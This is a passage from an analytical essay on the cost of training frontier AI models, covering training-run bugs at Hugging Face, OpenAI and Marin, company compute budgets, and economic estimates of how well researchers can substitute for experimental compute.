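Hugging Face says this left half the weights badly initialised. Copies that receive the same updates stay identical, so the network can learn little more than a narrower one could. This probably explains why the model performed so much like SmolLM2, which has just over half as many parameters.

Trials with the standard model could not have revealed this fault. That model had a billion parameters, few enough that Hugging Face did not need to split its layers across chips, so the faulty code never ran. Some other trials used the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. If Hugging Face split the layers in those, they all had the same fault, and comparing them with one another would not have shown it. Hugging Face could have tested for the fault with little compute by training a small model twice, once split across two chips and once unsplit.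 The two runs should have differed visibly.

Hugging Face published the whole compute budget, which is rare. The trials for later stages tested changes to the data and methods for longer texts.

| Use of compute | GPU-hours | Relative to the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 | 100% |
| Trials for pretraining | 69,120 | 25% |
| Trials for later stages | 46,080 | 17% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 17% |
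| Total | 437,760 | 158% |

More than 100 trials together used 42% as much chip time as the main run. None of them had to be close to the main run in size. A trial with the full model on 100 billion tokens took less than 1% of the main run's compute, and one with the billion-parameter model took about 300 GPU-hours, or 0.1%. The total was high because there were so many trials. Fixing one fault used as much chip time as all the trials for later stages.

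The increase in scale was also small. Hugging Face estimated that training the faulty model would have taken almost twice as much compute as training SmolLM2, for about the same performance. A team can therefore run into serious trouble after doubling its compute if the new run uses code that the old one did not.

Other faults in the SmolLM3 run only slowed it down. For example, the software that feeds text to the chips built an index that grew with the number of training steps. The index caused no trouble in short trials but repeatedly slowed the long run until the team replaced the software.

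During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI found a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the field uses. Training had kept crashing, perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, with symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes. OpenAI had written its own code for most calculations and suspected that first, but it relied on PyTorch for a few unusual cases. With certain data, torch.sum tried to read the wrong part of the computer's memory. Correcting one line of code stopped all the symptoms.

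This error had nothing to do with learning, and in principle a single chip could trigger it. But rare errors matter more in larger runs. If the risk of a crash is proportional to the number of chips, an error that stops a full run once every 1,000 steps would stop a trial on a hundredth of the chips once every 100,000 steps. Few trials last that long, and most engineers would blame a single unexplained crash on a bad chip.

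Marin's most expensive mistake was also a software and data fault. Near the end of a run, developers lower the learning rate and often add better data, in a stage called the cooldown. The Marin team discarded all 32,000 steps of its first cooldown because the training data accidentally included questions from the mathematics test GSM8K in an unusual format. This made the model worse at the same questions in the standard format, and it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The team had fixed the program that prepares the data but was still using an old copy of its output.

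Marin had also shuffled the data with a formula that took little compute, which left similar texts close together. Late in the cooldown the training loss suddenly shifted to a new level, although the loss on separate test text did not change. In the second cooldown, with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, the GSM8K score rose from 55% to 69%. Marin lost more compute to bad data handling than to the instability that made the run well known. The failed cooldown covered 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as went into the finished model, while each failed attempt to fix the loss spikes had lasted only a few thousand steps.

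### Hardware failures

Runs on more chips have more failures, even if each chip is as reliable as before. Suppose one chip in a thousand fails each month, and each failure stops the whole run for an hour and a half. The failure rate is hypothetical, but the delay is what SmolLM3's team faced before it set aside a spare machine. With 10,000 chips, the run stops ten times a month and loses 2% of its time. With 100,000 chips, it stops a hundred times a month and loses 21%. With a million chips, the next failure would usually come before the run had restarted.

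A developer can do this arithmetic in advance and anticipate the need for faster recovery. The failure rate is harder to predict. Tootoonchian said that new generations of hardware fail often at first and become more reliable as engineers learn their weaknesses. OpenAI also uses so many chips that it sees kinds of failure the manufacturers have never seen. A small cluster of the same chips would reveal the common faults, but not the rare ones or those in the network that connects several clusters.

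Experience with older, smaller systems helps a great deal. The Marin team began training on Google chips that other users could claim at any moment, but recovery from interruptions was almost automatic, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). When those chips became scarce, the team moved the run to an older type after a small software change. Neither the interruptions nor the move appeared to harm the model.

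### Which problems a cheaper test could have found

| Problem | Kind | Cheaper test |
|---|---|---|
| Growing attention scores, Kimi K2 | Learning | A mid-sized trial, which did find it |
| Loss spikes, Marin | Learning | Unclear, because smaller and larger models had been stable |
| Identical random seeds, SmolLM3 | Software | A small model, split and unsplit |
| Slow data software, SmolLM3 | Software | A tiny model trained for as many steps |
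| Test questions in the training data, Marin | Data | A text search, with no training |
| Poor shuffling, Marin | Software | A check of the order of the data, with no training |
| Summation error, GPT-4.5 | Software | Perhaps a long trial with the same code and data |
| New kinds of chip and network failure, GPT-4.5 | Hardware | None with far fewer chips |

Tests planned in advance could have caught most of these problems without a near-frontier experiment, and teams learn which tests to run by training more models. Hugging Face therefore recommends training a new model every two or three months, because a team that trains every quarter improves much faster than one that trains once a year. A company behind the frontier can gain this experience on small models. Companies at the frontier also have to learn how 100,000 new chips behave, which they can only do during large runs.

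The list may understate some of the problems that frontier companies meet and overstate others. Moonshot, Marin and Hugging Face were all working at scales that others had already passed, so somebody had usually met their learning problems before. A frontier company may meet more problems that are new to everyone, and it has commercial reasons to keep them secret. But frontier companies also have larger teams and better-tested software, so they may make fewer simple mistakes. OpenAI's account came from people who were proud of the model, and its best story is about a bug they solved. Nobody at OpenAI listed the failed trial runs or the features the team dropped.

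### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this was because OpenAI did not yet know how to use a new method at full scale.

Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

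OpenAI could in theory have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experiment compute and possibly the data. During reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt each problem many times, and each attempt takes longer and costs more with a larger model, so experiments are expensive too. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. So OpenAI took the new method as far as it could on a smaller model.

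By pretraining GPT-4.5, OpenAI learned how to pretrain at that scale, but not how to do reinforcement learning at the same scale. A company can therefore know how to do some parts of training at larger scales than others, and the least mature part may determine how large a model is worth training.

However, Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside. A simpler explanation, that large models are expensive to run, may account for part of the decision. OpenAI charged ten to fifteen times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and at launch was unsure whether to keep offering it to other software developers. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

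Post-training compute was also growing very fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months. Developers then have little time to learn from one scale before moving to the next. This growth can't continue for long, because once post-training matches pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies the cost of the whole run several times over. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale the new method.

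## What companies spend on trial runs

Few developers publish a compute budget as complete as Hugging Face's for SmolLM3. For large companies, outsiders have to estimate how much of the total spending on R&D compute went into final training runs. Denain and Wu did this in March 2026 for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong that January.

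| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

The remaining money, about $4.5 billion in OpenAI's case, paid for trial runs and many other things, so it is an upper limit on what these companies spent on trials.

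### How Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share

OpenAI's total comes from documents it gave investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so it must have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, doubled the research figure to $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training.

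This guess makes little difference to the result. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. If it had not spread the cost at all, the figures would be $4 billion and 12%. The documents also contain forecasts for the last quarter of the year, which is a larger worry.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million for final runs. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that its cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

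Chip time offers a rough check on these sums. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If it grew steadily, OpenAI had about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. Going by the spending figures, about three quarters of those went to R&D, and GPT-4.5's final run would have taken about 13% of the R&D share. By cost, the run was 8% of R&D. The chip-time estimate is more than 50% higher, but GPT-4.5's final run is a small part of the total by either method.

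### Converting FLOP into dollars

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the total is the better-known number. Neither company says what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu started from estimates of the compute used to train each released model and converted them with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, which is 9.89 × 10^14 for the Nvidia H800 chips they assumed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

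A run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of Beam's pretraining, needs 3.7 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and costs $7.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Denain and Wu considered pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour plausible. Across those ranges, the same run could cost between $4 million and $18.5 million.

To estimate how this uncertainty affects the shares, they drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and, where a company had not published enough about a model, training compute. Within each draw, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model. This is sensible because companies renting similar chips in the same year face similar conditions, but it means errors do not average out over many models. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the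 appendix. Using the middle of the appendix range instead of the middle of the main-text range roughly triples the estimated cost of reinforcement learning.

The largest single uncertainty is the training cost of Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator. Denain and Wu's middle estimate is $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Adding back only Hailuo 02 gives a share of about 16% at the low end of its cost range and about 48% at the high end. So the data don't establish that MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did.

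The totals have problems too. Another Epoch AI page lists MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost the same as what Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the shorter period is right, spending over a full year was higher and the share was lower. The same page lists Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025 as $183 million, which would leave only $33 million for the previous six months. Either Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, or the two figures cover different things. Z.ai's total also includes only fees paid to outside computing suppliers, although the company owns some hardware.

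### Matching spending to models

Companies pay to train a model months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in 2025. OpenAI's 2024 spending covers GPT-4.5, which was probably trained from May to September 2024 and came out in February 2025.

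This puts most final runs in the right year, but trial runs can come much earlier. If OpenAI prepared for later models about a year ahead, as it did for GPT-4.5, some of its 2024 spending went into models it released after the matching period ended.

In a fast-growing company, this can make trials look far more expensive than they are. For example, a developer might always spend 20% as much on trials as on the final run they prepare for. If it spends $100 million on a final run this year while preparing a run for next year that will cost ten times as much, it also spends $200 million on trials. The final run is then only a third of the year's spending, although final runs account for five sixths of the cost of developing each model. Companies seldom grow tenfold in a year, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it always lowers the final runs' share of annual spending while a company is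 expanding.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as in the first half of 2025. These figures come from the company's October 2026 filing for its share sale, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, according to the filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier.

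The filing does not separate spending on trial runs from spending on final runs. The $5.93 billion also includes the cost of staff using Claude in their own work, which is not training. The filing therefore confirms that R&D compute is very expensive, but it lacks the breakdown needed to add a fourth company to Denain and Wu's comparison.

Anthropic's draft prospectus provides a check on leaked figures. In December 2025, The Information reported projections from which Epoch AI derived Anthropic's spending for that year as $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, or $6.8 billion in all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the prospectus gives a total of $7.3 billion. The projections were therefore about 7% too low, which makes the leaked total for OpenAI easier to trust, though not its division between training and research.

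Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It contracts for most of its capacity long in advance and then decides how to use it. Its R&D spending therefore depends partly on how many chips it has and how many its customers need, as well as on what the next model requires. The split between R&D and other uses can change quickly. At Anthropic, R&D and internal use rose from about half of compute spending to two thirds within a year. At OpenAI, R&D fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

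Spending is a poor measure of how much computing a company gets, as an amended filing of 2 November shows. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.81 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so the third quarter alone cost more than the first half. But about $5 billion of that went to short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. If the short-term price per chip-hour was twice Anthropic's usual price, for example, the $5 billion would have bought only as much computing as $2.5 billion usually does.

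Epoch AI does not seem to have published a newer breakdown of spending on final runs and other R&D. Its September 2026 article on chip users still uses the 2024 estimate for OpenAI.

### Published training costs that leave research out

Earlier estimates of the final run's share were higher. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) assumes that developing a frontier model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, which would make the final run 25 to 83% of the total. In Denain and Wu's data, R&D compute costs 4.4 times as much as the final runs at MiniMax, 8.1 times at Z.ai and 10.4 times at OpenAI.

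Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind one model, whereas a company's annual total covers all its researchers' work, including work on products that are never released. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that experiments became several times more expensive in between. Open developers also report on particular models, and their multiples are low too. The Allen Institute for AI found that developing a series of its OLMo models had about half the environmental impact of the training runs themselves. That implies a multiple of about 1.5, close to the 1.6 for SmolLM3.

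DeepSeek published the best-known cost figure that leaves out research. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, the company put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at $2 each. The report states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model.

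DeepSeek's cost figure itself is believable. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the example above. Denain and Wu's assumptions give a cost of $4 million to $18.5 million for a run of that size, and DeepSeek's figure falls within that range. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies, its total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek has not published enough to check this.

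### What the rest of the money buys

OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5. Testing whether a recipe works at a larger scale should cost far less. Twenty trials, each a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's final run, would have cost about $780 million, or 17% of the $4.5 billion. If OpenAI had spent the same proportion on trials as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, its trials would have cost about $200 million. OpenAI may have spent much more on trials than in either example, but it had several other uses for the money.

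Spending on synthetic data can grow with the final training run even if the developer learns nothing new about how to train, because a larger run needs more text. A model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, compared with six to train on one. If a model of the same size generated all the text for a training run, generating it would take a third as much compute as the training. It could cost just as much in dollars, because chips usually reach lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

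Basic research also uses compute, but it isn't preparation for any particular training run. A team may spend months on a new architecture that it never adopts, or on understanding why an old one works. Some of these experiments are large, but teams run them to find a better method rather than to check that the current one still works with ten times the compute.

Unreleased models are harder to classify. A company might abandon a large run because its recipe failed at the new size, which is a cost the relearning view predicts, or it might train a model successfully and then cancel the product, in which case the cost isn't evidence about scaling. Both count as R&D outside the final runs, and a company's accounts don't distinguish them. Denain and Wu also leave out any models that the companies sold privately but never released publicly, although they doubt that this affects the result much.

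Some of the money pays for chips that sit idle, which happens more in experiments than in final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars. If OpenAI's other R&D achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the R&D FLOP instead of 9.6%, or 24% if it achieved a third. The same adjustments would raise MiniMax's share to 37% and 47%.

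### Whether a tenfold step forces the spending

OpenAI's R&D compute budget was 23 times as large as Z.ai's and 35 times as large as MiniMax's. OpenAI spent about 90% of its budget outside final runs, a slightly larger proportion than the two smaller companies did. MiniMax spent about $109 million outside its final runs, which is about 2% of OpenAI's budget. If that amount were enough to develop models at any scale, OpenAI could have put nearly all the rest of its budget into final runs.

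So a company with far more compute spends far more on experiments. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the small-runs view, in which trials become a negligible expense as final runs grow. But such a company may choose to test more ideas because it has the compute to do so. The companies were also in different positions, since OpenAI had nobody to copy at the frontier while the other two could learn from its example.

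Following one company over time avoids that problem, and OpenAI's record suggests that a company can expand its experiments without scaling up its final training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so a larger final run can't explain the increase unless OpenAI was already preparing one for a later model. Much of the money may have gone into reinforcement learning.

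According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute rose 17-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025, which is a large enough increase for a better test. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic has not said how much its final runs cost in either year, so the totals don't show how much it spent on trial runs.

To find out whether a tenfold increase in compute requires large trials, researchers would need to know the number, size and purpose of the trial runs one developer did before each of two successive models. Hugging Face has published most of this information for SmolLM3. If it did the same for a successor trained with ten times the compute, researchers could see whether the trials had grown along with the final run, though only at a scale that the largest companies passed years ago.

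## Economic models of researchers, compute and near-frontier experiments

Company budgets do not show whether developers run large experiments because they have to or because they can afford to. Economists have tried to find out by studying how easily research labour can replace compute. If a company that can't pay for more large experiments can make up for them with more or better researchers, human or AI, then a tenfold increase in training compute need not make its experiments ten times as expensive.

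Most of this work concerns a forecast called the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new chips. The number of automated researchers would grow enormously while the compute for their experiments stayed the same, so the forecast depends heavily on what researchers can do without more experiments.

### How the production function works

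A production function is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of one for frontier AI companies. They used a standard form:

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The formula assumes σ is the same for every mix of compute and labour.

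If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can raise its research effort without limit by adding researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and effort has a ceiling that only more compute can lift. At σ = 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and extra researchers achieve nothing. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, research effort grows by these factors:

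| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

The value of 0.7 comes from American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that sceptics have applied it to AI research because they lack a better estimate. If the value holds in AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about fivefold.

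To get from effort to progress, Whitfill and Wu use the equation

growth in A = θ·A^φ·F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many people work in parallel. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which earlier research considers possible. If σ is below 1, F reaches its ceiling and an explosion requires φ > 1. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

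### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The years they list for each company add up to only 25.) For each one they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute. If companies minimise their costs, the formula implies

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

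where K_res is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much per employee. Taken at face value, this makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

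This version treats a FLOP of research compute as equally useful whether the largest models use 10^20 FLOP or 10^26. Whitfill and Wu suspected that it becomes less useful as models grow, because companies need near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs whose size is a sizeable fraction, perhaps 1% or more, of the largest current training runs. So they also tried a version in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can afford:

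E = x·K_res/K_tra

Here K_tra is training compute and x describes how well the company can extrapolate from smaller runs. If research compute equals training compute, the company can afford one full-size experiment. If a thousandth of the full size is enough to learn the same thing, x is 1,000 and the company can afford 1,000 experiments. In the near-frontier version, the equation to estimate becomes

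ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln K_tra

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is now −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress without more near-frontier experiments. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

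In the near-frontier version, a company that increases K_tra tenfold cuts E to a tenth unless its research compute also grows tenfold, and with σ near zero, no number of AI researchers can compensate. In the raw-compute version, the same amount of research compute is as useful after the increase as before, and extra researchers can replace some of it.

But choosing between the versions means assuming how large trials must be. Each trial uses 1/x of the final run's compute, as in the earlier formula for trials. If trials can stay the same size in FLOP however large the final run becomes, as on the small-runs view, then x grows in proportion to K_tra, the two cancel, and E is proportional to research compute. The near-frontier version holds x constant, so trials have to grow with the final run, as on the ladder view. The regressions estimate how well researchers can replace experiments, given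 an assumed size for a useful experiment.

### Why the near-frontier estimate comes out near zero

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set K_res at one third of K_tra for every company and every year. They based this ratio on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. The assumption fixes E, the number of near-frontier experiments, at x/3 across the whole dataset, although the regression is meant to estimate how companies change that number when the price changes.

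The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. If K_tra/3 replaces K_res, the equation rearranges to

ln H = constant − σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln K_tra

Research compute no longer appears in the estimate of σ, which now only measures whether companies with a given amount of training compute employ fewer people when wages are high relative to the price of compute.

Suppose, for example, that the true σ is 2 and the relative price of compute halves, while the company's training runs stay the same size. The company should then use four times as much research compute per employee. If it buys four times as much and keeps all its staff, the dataset still records its research compute as a third of its training compute, which hasn't changed. Recorded compute per employee therefore stays the same, and the estimate of σ is 0. If the company instead doubles its research compute and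 halves its staff, the estimate is 1. The estimate equals the true value only if the company keeps its research compute constant and dismisses three quarters of its staff.

Growing AI companies did not dismiss researchers because chips got cheaper. An estimate near zero is therefore roughly what this method would produce for almost any true σ. (The error can also go the other way. If companies spent a smaller share on research as compute got cheaper, the estimate would be too high.)

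Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the near-frontier one "could be badly wrong" because they have in effect assumed a constant number of frontier experiments. The measured budgets don't fit this assumption well. In Denain and Wu's figures for 2024, OpenAI's R&D compute outside final training runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. That R&D figure covers more than research, and a constant ratio of nine would not distort the estimates, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. Changes in the ratio over time would distort them, but nobody outside the companies knows how large those changes were.

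The same problem weakens the best statistical argument for the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should leave the estimate of σ unchanged. Instead, it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But the regression's dependent variable is itself a third of training compute divided by staff, so adding training compute would explain most of its variation under either version. This is also why the near-frontier version accounts for 98% of the variation.

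Their other checks show that the estimate for raw compute is shaky too:

| Data or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

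Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, which is not quite true of the 0.89. It is below 1, which makes labour and compute weak complements, though chance could explain the difference from 1. The value from 2020 onwards, 1.49, is also less than one standard error above 1. Apart from fixed differences between companies, the raw-compute version attributes the whole rise in compute per employee to falling prices. Some of that rise surely happened because companies discovered that larger models worked better and investors funded their training.

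The near-frontier estimates are about zero or lower in every row, but this consistency does not rule out that the one-third assumption produced them. They are also less precise than they look, because the standard error of the main estimate is 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for their uncertainty about the underlying data. A σ of 0.7, as in manufacturing, is therefore still just within the usual 95% range.

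### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, answered the near-frontier argument before Whitfill and Wu made their estimates. He thinks the scarce input is experiments rather than compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because the frontier run uses those algorithms too.

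One of Davidson's two objections to this reply is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the largest run. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, x would rise, but they treat it as fixed, which rules out AI researchers becoming better than humans at learning from small trials. The controlled experiments support Davidson for some purposes. Ingenuity replaced compute in Marin's forecasts of the loss and in van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts of mathematics scores. The evidence is weaker for small improvements to a training recipe, such as a new optimizer with a 10% lead.

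Davidson's other objection is historical. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

The worldwide number of near-frontier experiments may be the wrong thing to count, though, because each company learns mainly from its own. A company whose experiment budget grows as fast as its final training runs can keep running the same number of experiments at the same relative size. The worldwide number can fall because fewer companies can afford such experiments, even while each leading company runs as many as before. We would then expect steady progress even if near-frontier experiments were essential, because the leading companies would have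 kept increasing their research budgets to run them.

This reply works only if each company's research budget kept up with its final runs. OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other R&D compute in 2024 would have paid for more than 1,000 runs at 1% of the size of GPT-4.5, but there is no comparable figure for 2015 or 2019. If a company's largest run took up a growing share of its compute, its supply of near-frontier experiments shrank too.

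In that case, Davidson's historical argument would be strong evidence against a very low σ. Suppose a company's near-frontier experiments fell to a tenth while its research staff grew tenfold. With equal weights, research effort would stay the same at σ = 1, fall to a fifth at σ = 0.5 and fall to a tenth at σ = 0. A slowdown that large would be hard to miss, even though estimates of algorithmic progress are rough. The dispute therefore depends on how K_res/K_tra has changed within each company, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

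Davidson also distrusts estimates from other industries, for reasons that apply to AI companies. Most of them compare years in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure effects soon after a change, before firms have reorganised to suit the new mix, and count workers without adjusting for their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Better researchers might choose experiments more wisely or stop hopeless ones early.

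Davidson's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. Davidson bases this on how much unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress, finding a limit below tenfold implausible and a limit below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. Someone who thinks most good ideas need a large test has no reason to share that intuition. Davidson adds that values within this range give similar forecasts early in an explosion. Yet with a thousand times the researchers and equal weights, effort grows 10-fold at a ρ of −0.2 and 32-fold at a ρ of 0, a considerable difference.

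### Measuring σ directly

Further statistical analysis of the same company records would probably not settle much, because the companies have never published the figures that matter. No new estimate of σ between research labour and compute seems to have appeared in 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1, but this describes how well one research task can replace another. The paper mentions that experimental compute might be a bottleneck and leaves the matter to future research.

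Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, treat the 2025 estimates as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They ask AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experimental compute and running AI models for research. With several years of this data, economists could replace the one-third assumption and run the regression properly, though it would still be hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed over those years.

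A controlled experiment could separate them. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and compute that research projects receive, or asking managers how they would trade one for the other. For example, a company could give some teams three researchers and others six, give half of each group ten times as much compute, and compare the improvements they find after three months. If doubling the staff helps about as much with little compute as with a lot, researchers are fairly good substitutes for experiments, at least over that range.

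That design would measure σ for raw compute. To learn whether near-frontier experiments matter, the company would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. Suppose two teams have the same compute, but one must improve a model of 10^21 FLOP and the other a model of 10^23 FLOP. If both find methods that work equally well at their target size, the size of the trials relative to the target matters little, but if the team with the larger target does clearly worse, it matters a lot. Developers could also test many known improvements at a series of sizes and record how often the right ones could be identified from the small tests, as *DataDecide* did for datasets.

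Experiments like these would be the best evidence about how trials at a few thousandths of the target size compare with trials at a tenth, but much weaker evidence about the frontier itself. Checking whether an improvement still works at 10^26 FLOP requires training a model with that much compute, which only a handful of companies can do. A three-month trial also can't show how a company would reorganise its research if AI researchers became abundant, so it might make compute seem more limiting than it would be after a few years.

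### What happened at Anthropic

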